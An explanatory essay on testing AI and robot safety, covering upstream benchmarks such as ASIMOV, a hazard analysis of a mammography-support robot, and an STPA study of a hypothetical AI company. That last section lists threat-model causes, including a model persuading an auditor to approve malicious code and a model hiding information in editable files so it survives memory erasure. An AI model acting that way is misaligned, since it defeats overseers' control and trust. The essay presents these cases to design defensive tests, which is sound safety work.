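*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the developer's work on the model "upstream" safety and the analysis of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. Upstream work measures what the model can do, mostly with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Downstream work starts from hazards and their causes.

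The same humanoid robot, for example, needs different tests in a care home and in a factory. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on contact force and very reliable control software. In a factory, maintenance staff are probably most at risk, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

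In the car industry, a "safety element out of context" is a part that engineers analyse before they know where it will go. McDermid and colleagues report that this analysis is difficult even for an electric motor. It has to cover every arrangement a carmaker might choose, such as putting one motor at each wheel or driving only the rear wheels. A general-purpose model can be built into systems in far more ways than a motor can.

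Upstream tests can still give the integrator (the company that builds the model into a working system) a list of ways the model tends to go wrong. For example, models often perform worse in surroundings unlike their training data, and the integrator has to work out what that means in a particular place. For a self-driving car moving from France to Germany, McDermid and colleagues would ask whether the road signs differ, and whether shared signs are the same size, so that the car can read them from the same distance. They describe passing on results in this way as speculative and in need of research.

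Downstream engineers can in turn warn developers about safeguards that fail together. For example, a second model that checks a robot's plans may add little protection if it comes from the same base model as the planner, because both may overlook the same dangers.

### From a hospital record to a test question

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks base upstream tests on real injuries. The first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), drew questions from hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the desired answer 94.7% of the time when its instructions included one set of written rules for robots, compared with 49.2% for random answers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) made the questions harder and added images and video.

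*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes scenarios based on a US database that collects about 500,000 injury records a year from the emergency departments of roughly 100 hospitals. One record concerns a three-year-old boy who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A language model turned each record into a short scenario and proposed an action for a robot, such as pointing to the child and telling the grandmother. A second model criticised the draft, partly to weed out actions that were obviously safe or unsafe. Five people then answered four questions about the result, and the researchers dropped scenarios on which the five people disagreed too much, leaving 319.

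| Question | Score of leading models, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? | 92.3% (average of three) |
| Would it be severe? | 88.7% (average of three) |
| How does the proposed action change the risk? | 74% (top models) |
| How severe would the injury be after the action? | 66% (top models) |

The three models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. They were better at naming a danger than at judging how an action would affect it, and the second skill is more important for a robot. The average also hides the most dangerous mistakes. Only 41 of the 319 proposed actions make an injury more likely, so a model could misjudge all 41 and still score 87% on the third question.

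In the video test, models had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. That average counts early and late answers equally, although stepping in half a second early does little harm compared with being half a second late, which may be too late to prevent the injury. Jindal and colleagues also compared early and late errors and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to step in earlier than GPT-5.

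A third test concerns the physical limits of a specific robot's body. For example, a model is told that the robot cannot lift anything over 20 kilograms and has to point to the objects in a picture that it may lift. The models broke such rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on just 200 examples, a Google robotics model had a lower violation rate than any of the others. The researchers also checked that this training had not noticeably reduced pointing accuracy, since a model could avoid breaking any rules by pointing at nothing.

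*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid robot when a person was close and resumed work once the area was clear. This last result is stronger evidence about a working system than the question scores are, because a robot actually had to stop.

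### What a correct answer leaves untested

The ASIMOV questions start from real injuries, much as safety-specific tests start from hazards, but most test the model's judgement without testing any physical safeguard. A robot prevents the poisoning only if its camera picks up the pill, the model responds in time and the grandmother is close enough to hear. The injury records come from ordinary accidents in 2023, so they are unlikely to include a robot arm trapping someone's hand against a worktop.

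In a test of finding key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, Gemini Robotics ER 2 was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels nearly half a metre in that time. If a robot works within reach of people, the integrator will probably need a faster sensor that can stop the arm without waiting for the model.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* recommends several layers of safeguards and warns that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company has not tested its models on every robot and makes users responsible for safe use. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and anything else in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. An integrator whose robot works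 near people could probably comply only if other safeguards prevented injuries whenever the model was wrong.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, considers ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it does not certify a whole system or settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends testing the entire chain from recognising a risk to stopping the robot, and repeating the tests after each model update. It also cites a study in which a language model acting as a safety judge missed nearly 83% of unsafe action sequences, either by calling them safe or by identifying the wrong step as unsafe.

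For a robot that relies on a model to stop near people, the integrator could move a dummy towards it with the camera partly covered, then with the network connection cut. A restart test should have two dummies enter the robot's area, then one leave while the other stays hidden behind a table. If the robot resumes work because its camera shows nobody, it has failed in much the same way as the Cruise car that drove on with a pedestrian underneath.

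*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) points out that running the most dangerous tests on people would be unethical, and that safety results from simulators often don't carry over to real robots. Testing real robots on dummies avoids both problems but takes time to set up. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) offer open-source software that automates setting up, running and ending physical tests, and they have used it on six robot controllers based on leading language models. Such software could reduce the work of repeating tests after an update, but the integrator still has to decide which hazards to test for.

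### A robot that holds patients during a mammogram

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) shows what a downstream analysis of a physical assistant involves. The prototype, MammoBot, uses two robotic arms to support patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the position for an X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients in place because of the radiation. MammoBot is built only for this procedure, which makes the analysis easier than it would be for a general-purpose robot.

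The team worked with radiographers, roboticists and people with limited mobility to divide the procedure into eight stages, from starting the robot to releasing the patient. They then used a method called SHARD to examine what would happen if each action or decision were missing, unwanted, early or late, or used a wrong value. Finally, they used STPA to look for unsafe actions by the radiographer or the patient.

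Many of the hazards could occur even when every part was working. A radiographer might start the X-ray before the patient was still, or approve a movement without checking its safety margins. A patient might move before the robot's arms had returned to rest. Training patients would not help much, since each would encounter the robot only about once every three years. The team instead changed the requirements so that the robot would block many unsafe steps.

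The stop function shows how the analysis leads to tests. The failures and causes below come from the study, while the tests are illustrations.

| Failure of the stop function | Possible cause | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does not recognise a request | Speech recognition fails | Say "stop" in weak and strained voices with the machine running | Both arms stop every time |
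| The robot stops too late | The operator's screen freezes | Freeze the screen during a movement and press the manual stop | Both arms stop within a set time |
| Only part of the robot stops | The command does not reach every controller | Block the normal stop command to one arm | The robot detects the fault and an independent stop halts both arms |
| The robot stops without a request | Speech recognition mishears a word | Play ordinary conversation during a session | False stops stay below a set rate, and the arms do not restart without confirmation |

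The team refined all 19 original requirements and added eight. A stop request must now reach the whole system through a channel that does not depend on the operator's screen. The X-ray must stay locked until the patient's posture is steady, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. A tester can check the lock by leaving one condition unmet at a time and trying to take an image.

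Other requirements are not ready to test. One requires the robot to wait for a "minimum stabilisation period" after the patient changes position, without specifying its length. Another requires the arms to adopt a low-force, low-rigidity posture after a fault or interruption. That should prevent them from squeezing the patient, but she may depend on them to stay upright. Testers would need to check that she does not slump before staff can reach her.

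Stefanakos and colleagues base the analysis on a model of the procedure and on expert judgement, and rate the hazards without estimating probabilities. The physical trials they describe used a weighted mannequin and a member of the research team at a mock X-ray machine. They present the requirements as a starting point for later testing and do not claim that MammoBot is safe.

### STPA applied to an AI company

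Hazard analysis can also cover a general-purpose model that controls no machinery. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a hypothetical AI company that uses a language model to write code and run experiments. The loss to prevent is the theft of confidential code. The control structure includes the model, the software around it, other models that monitor its work, human auditors and a team that can shut the model down.

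Mylius traced four unsafe control actions to possible causes:

- The team delays a shutdown because the company wants to finish urgent research and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- A command to erase the model's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing checks that the erasure worked.
- An auditor approves malicious code because the model has persuaded them that it is trustworthy.
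- The model stores information in files it may edit, so it keeps that information after its memory is erased.

Korbak and colleagues had sketched a safety case for the same scenario, and Mylius found that STPA made explicit several causes that the sketch had not. But Korbak and colleagues did not intend the sketch to be exhaustive, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether STPA is better than other methods. Mylius acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

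The causes suggest tests that no benchmark score could replace. An engineer could give the model a distinctive piece of information, erase its memory, and then search its answers and the files for that information. The company could also hold an unannounced shutdown drill during a busy week and time the response.

The study covers one threat at an imagined company, and Mylius chose the four actions as illustrations, without claiming they were the most important. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To indicate the effort involved, Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

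### Can anyone list the hazards of a general-purpose robot?

A general-purpose robot may have too many uses for anyone to list all its hazards. The usual argument is that an integrator can still analyse each deployment, because its context is limited. MammoBot supports this argument, because one procedure in one room gave the team a manageable set of steps to examine. Industrial standards similarly treat integration separately. An ISO proposal describes existing standards for industrial robots and for their integration, and an ISO working draft on industrial mobile robots leaves integration to a separate part.

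The reply is weaker for a robot in a private home, because its owner might ask it to cook, sort medicines and pick up a toddler on the same day, and there may be no professional integrator. The manufacturer can still list the ways the robot's body could hurt someone, such as hitting, crushing or falling on them. These are fairly few and depend little on the task, so limits on speed and force can reduce the risk of injury, and engineers can test those limits.

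Other hazards depend on what the robot is handling and who is nearby. A force limit does not stop a robot from handing a cup of hot coffee to a child. Nobody can list every such situation, so broad benchmarks such as ASIMOV and long trials in varied homes have to supply more of the evidence. The manufacturer can also narrow the operating domain, for example by blocking the robot from handling medicines until tests support allowing it.

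Standards for these robots still lag behind the technology. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which covers personal and professional robots, is a final draft awaiting approval to replace the 2014 edition. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers robots that must actively balance, is at the earlier committee stage. The need to balance complicates emergency stops, because a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. According to Parada, Gemini Robotics 2 can already control an entire humanoid.

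Even a capable integrator depends on the model's developer. A developer that supplies a model over the internet can change it, and the integrator usually cannot inspect the training data. Waymo's August 2025 release showed that changing one part of a system can make an older feature dangerous. An integrator therefore needs to know the model's common errors, receive notice of updates and be able to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. Without these, the integrator should assume that the model could give any command at any time, and test whether the other safeguards still prevent injury.
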